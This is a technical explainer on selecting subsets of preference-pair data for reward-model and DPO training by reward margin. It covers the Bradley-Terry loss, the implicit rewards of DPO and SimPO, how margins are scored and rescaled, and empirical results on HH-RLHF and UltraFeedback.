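# Selecting preference pairs by reward margin, difficulty and diversity

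## Preference pairs, what models learn from them, and why to prune

Preference data selection means training a model on a subset of the available preference pairs instead of all of them. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it. A person, or another model acting as judge, labels the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers helpfully and declines dangerous requests.

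Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, which scores responses. Developers train the reward model to score chosen responses above rejected ones, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Public collections contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and several studies report that training on a well-chosen tenth of the pairs produces as good a model as training on all of them. Most of those studies used DPO, so their results may not apply to training a reward model.

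### What a pair looks like

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a few preference pairs in full. One prompt contains a short passage about Tabasco sauce and asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The chosen response is 0, with the explanation that Tabasco is a brand and that not all hot sauce is Tabasco. The rejected response is 1, with no explanation. A reward model scored the chosen response 10.3 and the rejected one 3.4. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, which is 6.9 for this pair.

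Another prompt proposes a game in which the user and the model take turns adding sentences. Both responses cheerfully accept and ask for the first sentence. The pair is a near tie, with scores of 13.7 and 13.0 (a margin of 0.7), and it is hard to see what a model should learn from the difference.

However, a large margin does not guarantee a correct label. In a third pair, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called, and asks for "No answer" if the accompanying film plot does not contain the answer. The plot does not contain it, so the rejected response is correct to decline. The reward model that supplied the label still scored the chosen response, "Impis", 6.2 points higher.

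### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

Reward-model training and DPO both rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

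Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing.

To build a reward model, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a fine-tuned language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

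reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

and training minimizes its average over the collection. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, m. The loss is 0.69 at m = 0, falls to 0.018 at m = 4 and rises to 4.02 at m = −4, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round with confidence.

Real preferences may not satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when they don't, training on this loss yields the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the preferences in the data. Closeness is averaged over the pairs, weighted by how often each comparison occurs. Removing pairs can therefore change what the model converges to, as well as how fast it converges.

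### DPO and the implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of the reinforcement-learning stage: maximize the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the language model before preference training. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. With π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for those of the reference model, the best possible solution is

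π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes their difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

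DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β log(π / π₀), the implicit reward. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5. The implicit rewards are then 0.3 and −0.5, and the implicit margin is 0.8.

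Although reward modeling and DPO share a formula, a reward model only has to rank responses, while DPO changes the probabilities of the text the model generates. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO can lower the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. A pair that teaches a reward model a useful distinction may therefore have side effects in DPO, so a selection rule that works for one kind of training needs a separate test on the other.

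### How much each pair counts

Both losses have the form −log σ(m), so one derivation covers them. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). Dividing by σ(m), as the derivative of the logarithm requires, leaves 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m). The gradient for one pair is therefore

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) × gradient of m

A training step moves against the gradient and so raises the margin, and σ(−m) is the weight of the pair in that step.

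| Margin m | Probability that the chosen response is preferred, σ(m) | Weight in the gradient, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

A pair at m = 0.2 has 25 times the weight of a pair at m = 4. Among the pairs that a model already ranks as labelled, near ties get the most weight. Negative-margin pairs, whose rejected response scores above the chosen one, get even more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

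Near ties also have the least certain labels. If the true margin is 0.2, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 45 labels in 100 will favor the response with the lower true reward. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found evidence that scores track certainty in this way when they sorted test pairs by score difference in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The accuracy of reward models trained on helpfulness data closely followed the logistic curve, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

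Together, these two facts make near ties a source of noise. If a model has already learned the correct margin of 0.2 and is shown 100 labels for comparisons of this kind, 55 of them push the margin up with weight 0.45, and 45 push it down with weight 0.55. The pushes cancel on average, but their total size, ignoring direction, is about 14 times as large as at a margin of 4. Most collections have only one label per pair, so the pushes can cancel only across similar pairs, and a small subset may not contain enough of them.

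Some near ties are worth keeping, because a pair's weight depends on the margin that the model in training currently assigns, while the certainty of its label depends on how clearly people prefer one response. A pair can be obvious to people and still be a near tie for the model, and that is the kind of pair worth training on. At the first step of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Much of the disagreement about which margins to keep comes from differences in whose margin each study measured.

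### Reasons to prune

The most obvious reason to prune is label noise. Labellers in the summarization project of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that such errors shrink the learned parameters towards zero when the reward is linear in some set of features. As a simpler example, suppose one label in ten flips at random. A response with a true probability of 0.98 of being preferred is then labelled as preferred with a probability of about 0.89, and the reward margin that best fits the data drops from 4 to about 2, so the model still ranks the two responses correctly but with much less confidence.

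Correctly labeled pairs can still be useless if they are redundant. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of their reward model already ranked most of the ordinary safety pairs in one source correctly, so they dropped those pairs and kept only adversarial ones. A single family of synthetic data also made up about 93% of their starting mixture and risked outweighing the rest. Returns diminish even without such imbalances. In Anthropic's experiments, reward model accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs improves accuracy about as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

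Pruning also reduces training compute, which grows in proportion to the number of pairs. DPO needs four probabilities for each pair, since both the trained model and the reference model must process both responses. Selection also takes compute, because it requires scoring the whole collection first. Scoring takes less compute than training on the same pairs, but pruning saves the most when a team trains on the subset many times.

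An alternative to removing pairs is to reweight them in the loss. Liu and colleagues tried seven loss variants on a reward model with 27 billion parameters, including focal loss, which puts extra weight on pairs that are hard for the model. None beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss on average, although focal loss came within 0.2 points.

### Selection as a problem

Given a collection of N labelled pairs, the task is to choose k of them so that a model trained on those k performs as well as possible on a stated target. The share k/N is the retention ratio. Testing every subset is impossible, because there are more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose 6,000 pairs out of 60,000 and each would need its own training run. Researchers instead give every pair a score, such as its margin, and keep the k highest, as Huang and colleagues do. Because each pair is scored alone, the chosen pairs may be individually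 excellent but redundant. To test a score, researchers train the same model in the same way on a random control, which is a randomly drawn subset of the same size, and compare the results.

The words "on a stated target" matter because the quality of a subset depends on its intended use. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public collections and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%, and the model trained on UltraFeedback scored highest.

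Pruning chooses among pairs that are already labelled, so it can use the labels, for instance to drop pairs whose label conflicts with a reward model's scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead chooses which pairs to label. For each prompt, it picks two responses from several candidates before a judge decides which is better. This saves annotation, but the choice cannot depend on the label.

### The datasets

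Five collections recur in the selection literature. People's choices supply the labels in three of them.

- **TL;DR** comes from Stiennon and colleagues and holds 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts.
- **HH-RLHF** is Anthropic's collection of dialogues, with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic left out every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest available strength of preference, so some pruning of near ties had taken place before anyone downloaded it.
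- **SHP**, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, pairs Reddit comments on the same post and infers the preference from readers' votes.
- **UltraFeedback** has 63,967 prompts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected four responses to each from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which yields 340,025 pairs. Many selection experiments keep the prompts but replace the responses with on-policy ones, sampled from the model that is to be trained, and let a reward model do the labelling.
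- **The Skywork 80K set** is itself a product of selection. Liu and colleagues cut about 378,000 public pairs to 81,973, favouring mathematics, code and responses with high average scores. A second version drops about 5,000 prompts that overlapped with a common test.

The Skywork developers have since built another set. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained on 26 million curated pairs and discarded another 14 million. For one experimental model, it added some of the discarded pairs back with their labels reversed.

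### The tests

RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 prompts in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response, and the score is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Newer tests have superseded it. The best model of Liu and colleagues reached 93.8% in 2024. Further filtering of the data took an unreleased version to 96.8%, but they could not tell whether the gain reflected a better reward signal or overfitting. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, the RewardBench score correlated negatively with the quality of the language models trained with them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses new prompts written by people and requires the reward model to pick the best of more than two responses. It is much harder. In the experiments of *ActiveUltraFeedback*,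 a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs scored about 0.58 on it.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test language models, so they appear mostly with DPO results. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Its predecessor, AlpacaEval, favored long answers, so the newer version reports a length-controlled win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes this rate as the output of a logistic regression that removes the effect of differences in length. The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard consists of difficult prompts filtered from crowdsourced conversations. Its developers report in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) that it agrees with the Chatbot Arena ranking 98.6% of the time and costs $20 per evaluation.

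## Scoring the margin of each pair

Selecting pairs by margin requires a margin for each pair, and its value depends on the scorer. An explicit margin comes from a separate reward model, and an implicit margin comes from a language model's probabilities. Margins can also come from people rating how strongly they prefer one response, or from averaging the scores of several reward models. Most of the computation is spent on forward passes, each of which runs a model once over a prompt and a response.

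| Source of the margin | What must exist first | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | A trained reward model | 2 forward passes |
| DPO implicit reward | A DPO-tuned model and its reference model | 4 forward passes |
| SimPO implicit reward | Any language model | 2 forward passes |
| Human strength ratings | Trained annotators | 3 to 5 judgements in HelpSteer3 |
| Average over M reward models | M trained reward models | 2M forward passes |

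### A separate reward model

explicit margin = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The reward model runs once over each response. A negative margin means that the scores contradict the label.

Huang and colleagues and Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, use the absolute difference, which discards the sign. This doesn't change Huang's explicit margins, because a reward model labelled the pairs and the chosen response always had the higher score. But people labelled Lin's pairs, which came from HH-RLHF. A pair with a margin of −5 gets the same score as one with a margin of 5, so a probable labelling mistake counts as a clear preference.

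An explicit margin can be no more accurate than the reward model that computes it. Deng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which led RewardBench for its size at the time. On HH-RLHF, selecting pairs for DPO by its margins still worked slightly worse than selecting at random, which they attribute to kinds of preference that were unfamiliar to the reward model. Two reward models can also give the same pair very different margins. Deng and colleagues built pairs from the on-policy responses that one strong reward model scored furthest apart. Another reward model, with a similar RewardBench score, gave the two responses in some of those pairs nearly equal scores.

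### The implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model

implicit margin = β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

This is the margin from the DPO loss, with π now a model that has finished DPO training. Computing it takes four forward passes per pair. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) scored 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which takes about 244,000 passes. A team runs these passes only once, since it can store the margins and try several cut-offs.

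Four passes through a smaller model can still take less compute than two through a larger one, because the compute for a pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Two passes through an 8-billion-parameter reward model take more compute than four passes through a 3-billion-parameter language model, and four times as much as four passes through a 1-billion-parameter one.

A team can score pairs with a different model from the one it wants to train. Qi and colleagues scored pairs with a published Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO, and used its earlier checkpoint as the reference. They then trained two other models on the selected pairs, one as a reward model and one with DPO. They note that the method requires access to both checkpoints and that any bias in the scoring model can carry over into the selected subset. Deng and colleagues made their own scorer by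 running DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with just 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.

Length can also distort an implicit margin. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can have a large implicit reward from small changes per token. If DPO raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 10-token response gains 0.1 and a 500-token response gains 5. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, although Qi and colleagues report that their selection method is still effective without this correction.

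### Before preference training starts

Sometimes a team wants the margin that its own model assigns now, before any preference training. The DPO formula is useless for this, because every implicit margin is zero until the model differs from its reference. Huang and colleagues therefore borrowed the implicit reward of SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a variant of DPO that works without a reference model:

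SimPO implicit reward = β log π(y | x) / |y|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response, so this is β times the average log-probability per token. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −50, while the rejected one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20. The rejected response's total is higher by 30, largely because it is short. The averages per token are −0.5 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, so with β at 2, the margin is 1 in favor of the chosen response.

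This score measures how predictable a text is to the language model, not how good it is, so a fluent mistake can outscore a correct answer in unusual wording. But the score can also be right where a reward model is wrong. On the question about Zulu soldiers, the reward model wrongly favored "Impis", while the language model's SimPO margin was −5.5, in favor of declining to answer.

### Human strength ratings

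Annotators can say how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators grade each of 40,476 pairs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

The team dropped every pair that any annotator had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two grades apart. It averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number, so ratings of −1, −1 and 1, which average −0.33, became zero.

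A zero therefore means that mild preferences cancelled out. The HelpSteer3 team released these pairs but did not train reward models on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier collection, explains that a near-zero average signals low confidence and may add noise to reward model training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA also removed the zeros, cutting HelpSteer3 from about 40,000 pairs to 36,000, before training its reward model.

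The sign of the final rating gives the label and its size gives the margin, so a human-rated pair cannot have a negative margin. The scale has only three sizes above zero, so a team that wants exactly the top tenth of pairs has to break ties another way. Collecting these ratings is also expensive. HelpSteer3 needed at least 121,000 judgements, each with a short written justification, from more than 6,400 people.

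The HelpSteer3 annotators agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The team attributes part of this agreement to its filtering, which removed outlying ratings and disputed pairs, so unfiltered ratings would be less consistent.

Even five annotators cannot measure the strength of a preference precisely. Lin and colleagues calculated how many labels a pair needs before the share of people who prefer one response is known to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. A pair needs 97 labels if people split evenly and 35 if nine in ten prefer the same response. They judged that much annotation unaffordable and used a reward model's margin to estimate preference strength instead.

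### Several reward models

A single reward model has quirks that depend partly on chance, such as the order in which it saw the training data. Averaging over several models reduces them. For M reward models that give a pair margins m₁ to m_M, the mean and the spread are

μ = (m₁ + … + m_M) / M

s = √(((m₁ − μ)² + … + (m_M − μ)²) / M)

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) measured each pair's margin with ten reward models. An early version appeared in January 2024 as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained all ten models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different random orders, then scored the whole training set with each model. They call a pair's mean margin across the models its "preference strength".

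About a quarter of the pairs had a negative mean, even though the ten models had trained on those very labels. Many others lay close to zero. Three examples show the range:

- One prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. The mean margin is −5.86, with a spread of 0.75.
- Another prompt asks for help with a running routine. Both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. The mean margin is 0.003, with a spread of 0.22.
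- A third prompt requests a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. The mean margin is 9.16, with a spread of 0.99.

The spread is widest for the clearest preferences, so a wide spread does not indicate a near tie. The ratio of the mean to the spread is more informative. In the first example, the mean is almost eight times the spread, so the ten models' scores clearly contradict the label. In the second, the mean is about a hundredth of the spread, so its sign is meaningless.

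Ten models require ten training runs and twenty forward passes per pair. They also share their training data, so averaging cannot remove an error that all of them learned from it. If annotators favored long responses, for instance, all ten models may score long responses too high, and the small spread would wrongly suggest that the margin is reliable.

### Whether margins track agreement

A margin is useful for selection only if it reflects how clear the preference is. Lin and colleagues tested this by drawing 512 pairs from the HH-RLHF training set and having GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. They sorted the pairs by absolute margin, computed with a reward model trained on the full set, and split them into fifths.

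In the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it agreed with the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest margins, it was unanimous on more than 50% of pairs and agreed with 83% of the labels. Each fifth has only about 102 pairs, so a difference between two fifths has a sampling error of about seven points. The gap in label agreement is therefore convincing, but the gap in unanimity is less so.

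In the ten-model study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran a similar check on the HH-RLHF validation set, which the reward models had not trained on. They had GPT-4 label the pairs, sorted them by mean margin and compared groups of 500. The original labels matched GPT-4's in 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest. The lowest margins are negative, so sorting by absolute margin would mix those pairs with the highest group, which may be one reason why Lin's top fifth reached only 83%.

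Both checks use GPT-4 as the standard, but it is now an old model and makes mistakes. HelpSteer3 reports its accuracy on RewardBench as 86.0%, well behind the best reward models. Some of the apparent labelling errors are therefore probably errors by GPT-4.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also studied what a reward model learns from pairs with different margins. They sorted the HH-RLHF training set by mean margin, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone.

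| Position in the training set, from lowest margin to highest | Mean margin | Result on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below zero | Accuracy below chance |
| 20% to 40% | Around zero | Accuracy of about 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Positive | Useful accuracy |
| Highest 10% | Strongly positive | Useful accuracy, but not the best |

For the tenth of pairs with the highest margins, training loss fell faster than in the other groups while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Pairs from a summarization dataset gave similar results.

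The result for the lowest 20% is not very surprising, because those pairs conflict with what ten models learned from the whole collection. A model trained only on them should learn roughly the opposite. The GPT-4 check is better evidence that many of the labels are wrong. The researchers kept these pairs but reversed or softened their labels in the loss.

A reward model's margin may not reflect how much people agree about a pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a reward model trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair. The model gave similar margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which no annotator opposed the majority's choice. This remained true after training on every annotator's label instead of one combined label.

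This is compatible with the two GPT-4 checks, because asking one judge 12 times measures how certain that judge is, while asking several people also measures how much their values and tastes differ. Some people want a blunt answer and others a gentle one, but a reward model that has learned to favor gentle answers will assign a large margin despite that disagreement. Large margins therefore help filter out careless labels, but they don't show that people agree.

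### Explicit and implicit margins compared

The equation behind DPO implies that the explicit and implicit margins of a pair are equal, but only if the language model is the best possible one for the reward.

In practice, explicit and implicit margins barely correlate. Deng and colleagues plotted explicit margins from the Skywork reward model against implicit margins from their small DPO-tuned model. On UltraFeedback, pairs with high implicit margins had a broad range of explicit margins, including strongly negative ones, and the reverse was also true. The other datasets they plotted looked much the same.

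The theory fails here because its condition does not hold. The DPO-tuned model had seen only 2,000 pairs, so it was far from the best possible model for any reward. The labels on those pairs also reflected different preferences from those the Skywork model had learned. Switching from one kind of margin to the other will therefore select a very different subset, which is why some researchers combine the two.

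Implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly, so the smaller model can be used in place of the larger one to score pairs with less compute. The correlation shows that the measurement is repeatable, but not that it is accurate, because two models from the same family, tuned in the same way, can easily make the same mistakes.

### Scoring pairs the model has not seen

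A model should not score pairs that it trained on. Training pushes the margin of every pair toward its label, whether or not the label is correct. Deng and colleagues found that, during DPO, the loss fell about as quickly on pairs with the most negative margins as on pairs with the most positive ones. After enough training, a mislabelled pair can have a clearly positive margin, so the scorer can no longer flag it.

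Lin and colleagues scored pairs with a reward model that had been trained on them. The ten-model study did the same when ranking its training set, so the quarter of pairs with negative mean margins may understate the conflict between labels and models. This flaw probably did not create Lin's trend, though, because memorizing labels would enlarge the margins of confusing pairs as well as clear ones, which would weaken the relationship between margin and GPT-4's consistency.

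Deng's approach largely avoids scoring pairs that the scorer was trained on, because the 2,000 tuning pairs are only about 3% of UltraFeedback. A team with enough compute can instead split its collection in half, train a scorer on each half, and use each scorer on the half it wasn't trained on. The training data of ready-made reward models needs to be checked. For example, the Skywork 80K set includes pairs from HelpSteer2, so a Skywork reward model is a poor choice for scoring HelpSteer2.

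The opposite mistake is to pick a scorer whose training did not cover the kind of preference in the collection, as seems to have happened with the Skywork model on HH-RLHF. Tuning a scorer on a small random sample of the collection reduces both risks.

### Why scorers cannot share a threshold

The Bradley-Terry model maps each margin to a probability, but the scale of real scores depends on the scorer. If a scorer ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score still lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing until training stops or another constraint limits them.

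Lin's reward models, trained in the same way on the same HH-RLHF pairs, gave average absolute margins of 1.11 (3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA), 1.28 (Llama 2) and 1.33 (Mistral). A rule such as "keep every pair with a margin above 1.2" would therefore select different numbers of pairs depending on the base model. The Nemotron-Cascade developers had a related problem when penalizing responses that mixed languages. Reward scores have no lower bound, so no fixed penalty was certain to be low enough. They instead gave these responses the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

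Qi and colleagues multiply the implicit margin by the constant β, while Deng and Lin leave β out. With β at 0.1, the same pair has a margin ten times smaller under the first convention. This doesn't change the ranking of pairs, but a threshold taken from one paper is wrong for the other.

The simplest remedy is to rank the pairs under one scorer and keep a fixed share, as Qi and colleagues do. Teams that need to compare scorers can first put the margins on a common scale. Deng and colleagues choose a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each scorer, move any margin outside the limits to the nearest one, and calculate

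rescaled margin = (m − L) / (U − L)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and outliers cannot dominate it. They treat it as an approximate probability that the label is correct, but it is not calibrated. For example, they set L to −2, so if U were 6, an exact tie would get 0.25 instead of 0.5.

A single threshold can exclude too many pairs of one kind, even within one dataset. In HelpSteer3, ratings for the general, science and code pairs cluster around −2 and 2, while ratings for the multilingual pairs cluster around zero. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, who may have learned to rate more cautiously. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. Either way, keeping only pairs with an absolute rating of 2 or more would remove a disproportionate share of the multilingual pairs. Ranking pairs within each group avoids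 this.

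## Keeping the pairs with large margins

A simple selection rule is to rank the pairs by margin and keep the top ones. The usual reason is that large margins indicate reliable labels, and the GPT-4 checks on HH-RLHF support this. Lin and colleagues add a mathematical argument based on the reward-model loss, and Deng and colleagues add one based on how noisy labels distort what a model learns.

### The squared-error argument

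Suppose 70 people in 100 would prefer response A to response B. An ideal loss would count both opinions, with a weight of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B. If p is the true probability of preferring A, and m is A's reward minus B's, this is

expected loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Most collections have only one label per pair. If that label is A, training uses −log σ(m), as if everyone agreed. Because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) equals m, the gap between the two losses is simply

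expected loss − single-label loss = (1 − p) × m

Lin and colleagues square this gap and average it over the collection:

mean squared error = average of (1 − p)² m²

They then split the average into two factors:

mean squared error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × average of m²

The bracket shrinks when preferences are strong (a high mean of p) and similar in strength (a low variance of p). They conclude that a reward model should be trained on pairs with high, uniform margins, since a larger margin implies a higher p.

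Splitting the average of the product into a product of averages is a mistake, because the two are equal only if the factors are uncorrelated, and here both depend on the margin m. As m grows, (1 − p)² falls and m² rises. The conclusion also overlooks the average of m², which increases when a team selects large margins. In the best Llama 2 run, selection raised the mean absolute margin from 1.28 to 1.89 and the average of m² by about 60%.

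Without the split, and with p = σ(m) as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the contribution of each pair is easy to calculate.

| Margin m | Preference probability p | Contribution (1 − p)² m² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.072 |
| 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

An exact tie adds nothing to this error, and a pair at m = 0.2 adds almost as little as a pair at m = 4. The contribution peaks near m = 1.3, close to the average margin in the full collection. To minimize the error, a team would remove pairs with middling margins and keep those with the smallest and largest, so the derivation gives no reason to remove near ties.

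It also leaves out wrong labels, because it assumes the label always favors the response most people prefer. If the label is instead a random draw from people's preferences, the average squared gap becomes p(1 − p)m². This is still zero at a tie, but it peaks at a larger m, about 2.4.

Near ties look harmless here because the calculation compares losses. At a tie, both labels give a loss of 0.69, so a wrong label doesn't change the loss. But it reverses the gradient, so comparing gradients would again show that near ties are the noisiest pairs.

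Pukdee and colleagues provide separate theoretical support. They prove error bounds for learning a reward from comparisons, and find that the number of comparisons a model needs depends on the size of the margins and on how well the comparisons connect different responses to each other. Rewards with large margins are easier to learn. However, removing pairs from a fixed collection can weaken the connections even as it raises the average margin.

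### Reward models trained on HH-RLHF

Lin and colleagues tested their rule on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They trained a reward model on all of them, ranked the pairs by its absolute margins and kept between 40% and 90%, holding the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant. They then trained a new reward model on each subset and on a random control of the same size.

Reward models trained on large-margin subsets ranked 1,000 test pairs about as accurately as those trained on random control subsets. However, what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, the average of σ(m) over the test pairs, rose as the large-margin subsets got smaller and fell as the random subsets got smaller.

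A higher average of σ(m) may only reflect larger scores. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of test pairs correctly and every margin is either 1 or −1. Its average σ(m), or calibrated accuracy, is 0.59. Doubling all its scores raises this to 0.65, although the model still ranks the same pairs correctly. Calibrated accuracy also does not test calibration in the ordinary sense, which is whether the model is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%.

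The language models trained with these reward models did improve. GPT-4 compared their answers with the chosen responses for 512 test prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with the retention ratio of the best subset in brackets. The last row gives results for DPO, with margins from a DPO-tuned model.

| Model | Before preference training | Full set | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset |
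|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 (90%) | 73.6 (60%) |

Picking the best of several subsets by their test results exaggerates the benefit of selection over using the full set. But the random controls had the same advantage, and the large-margin subsets still beat them by 6 to 11 points. They also scored higher at nearly every retention ratio. The sampling error of such a difference is about three points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

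It is less clear why reward models that were no more accurate produced better language models. The test labels may be as noisy as the training labels, which would hide a real improvement in accuracy. The reward models' scores may also differ in scale. In reinforcement learning, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Unless the training code normalizes rewards, a reward model with more spread-out scores will therefore move the language model further from the reference model. Rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread before reinforcement learning would separate these explanations.

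Lin and colleagues also tried keeping the pairs with the smallest margins, and the accuracy of the reward models dropped below 50%. This is stronger evidence against near ties in HH-RLHF than the derivation, and it agrees with the ten-model study, where reward models trained on groups with margins around zero had roughly chance accuracy. Lin and colleagues also checked the Llama 2 reward models for sycophancy and other unwanted tendencies. The results varied a lot with the retention ratio, but selection did not make these tendencies worse overall.

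At a much larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* used the sign of the margin instead of its size. It kept every pair whose label had a probability above 0.5 under its current best reward model, which means every pair with a positive margin, including near ties. A language model then judged the remaining pairs.

### Parameter shrinkage and inflation

Deng and colleagues give a different reason to select large margins. They start from the shrinkage that label noise causes when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The labels depend on the true margin plus a random error, which could come from careless annotators or a flawed reward model.

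Random errors in the margin shrink the learned weights towards zero, even if the errors average to zero, because the logistic curve flattens as the margin grows. Suppose the true margin is 2, and the error is 2 or −2 with equal probability. The noisy margin is then 4 or 0, and the better response wins with a probability of 0.98 or 0.50. The average is 0.74, compared with 0.88 without the error. A probability of 0.74 corresponds to a margin of about 1.05, so a model trained on these labels learns only about half the true margin. The same happens to other pairs. If the errors are so large that every label is a coin flip, the best weights are all zero.

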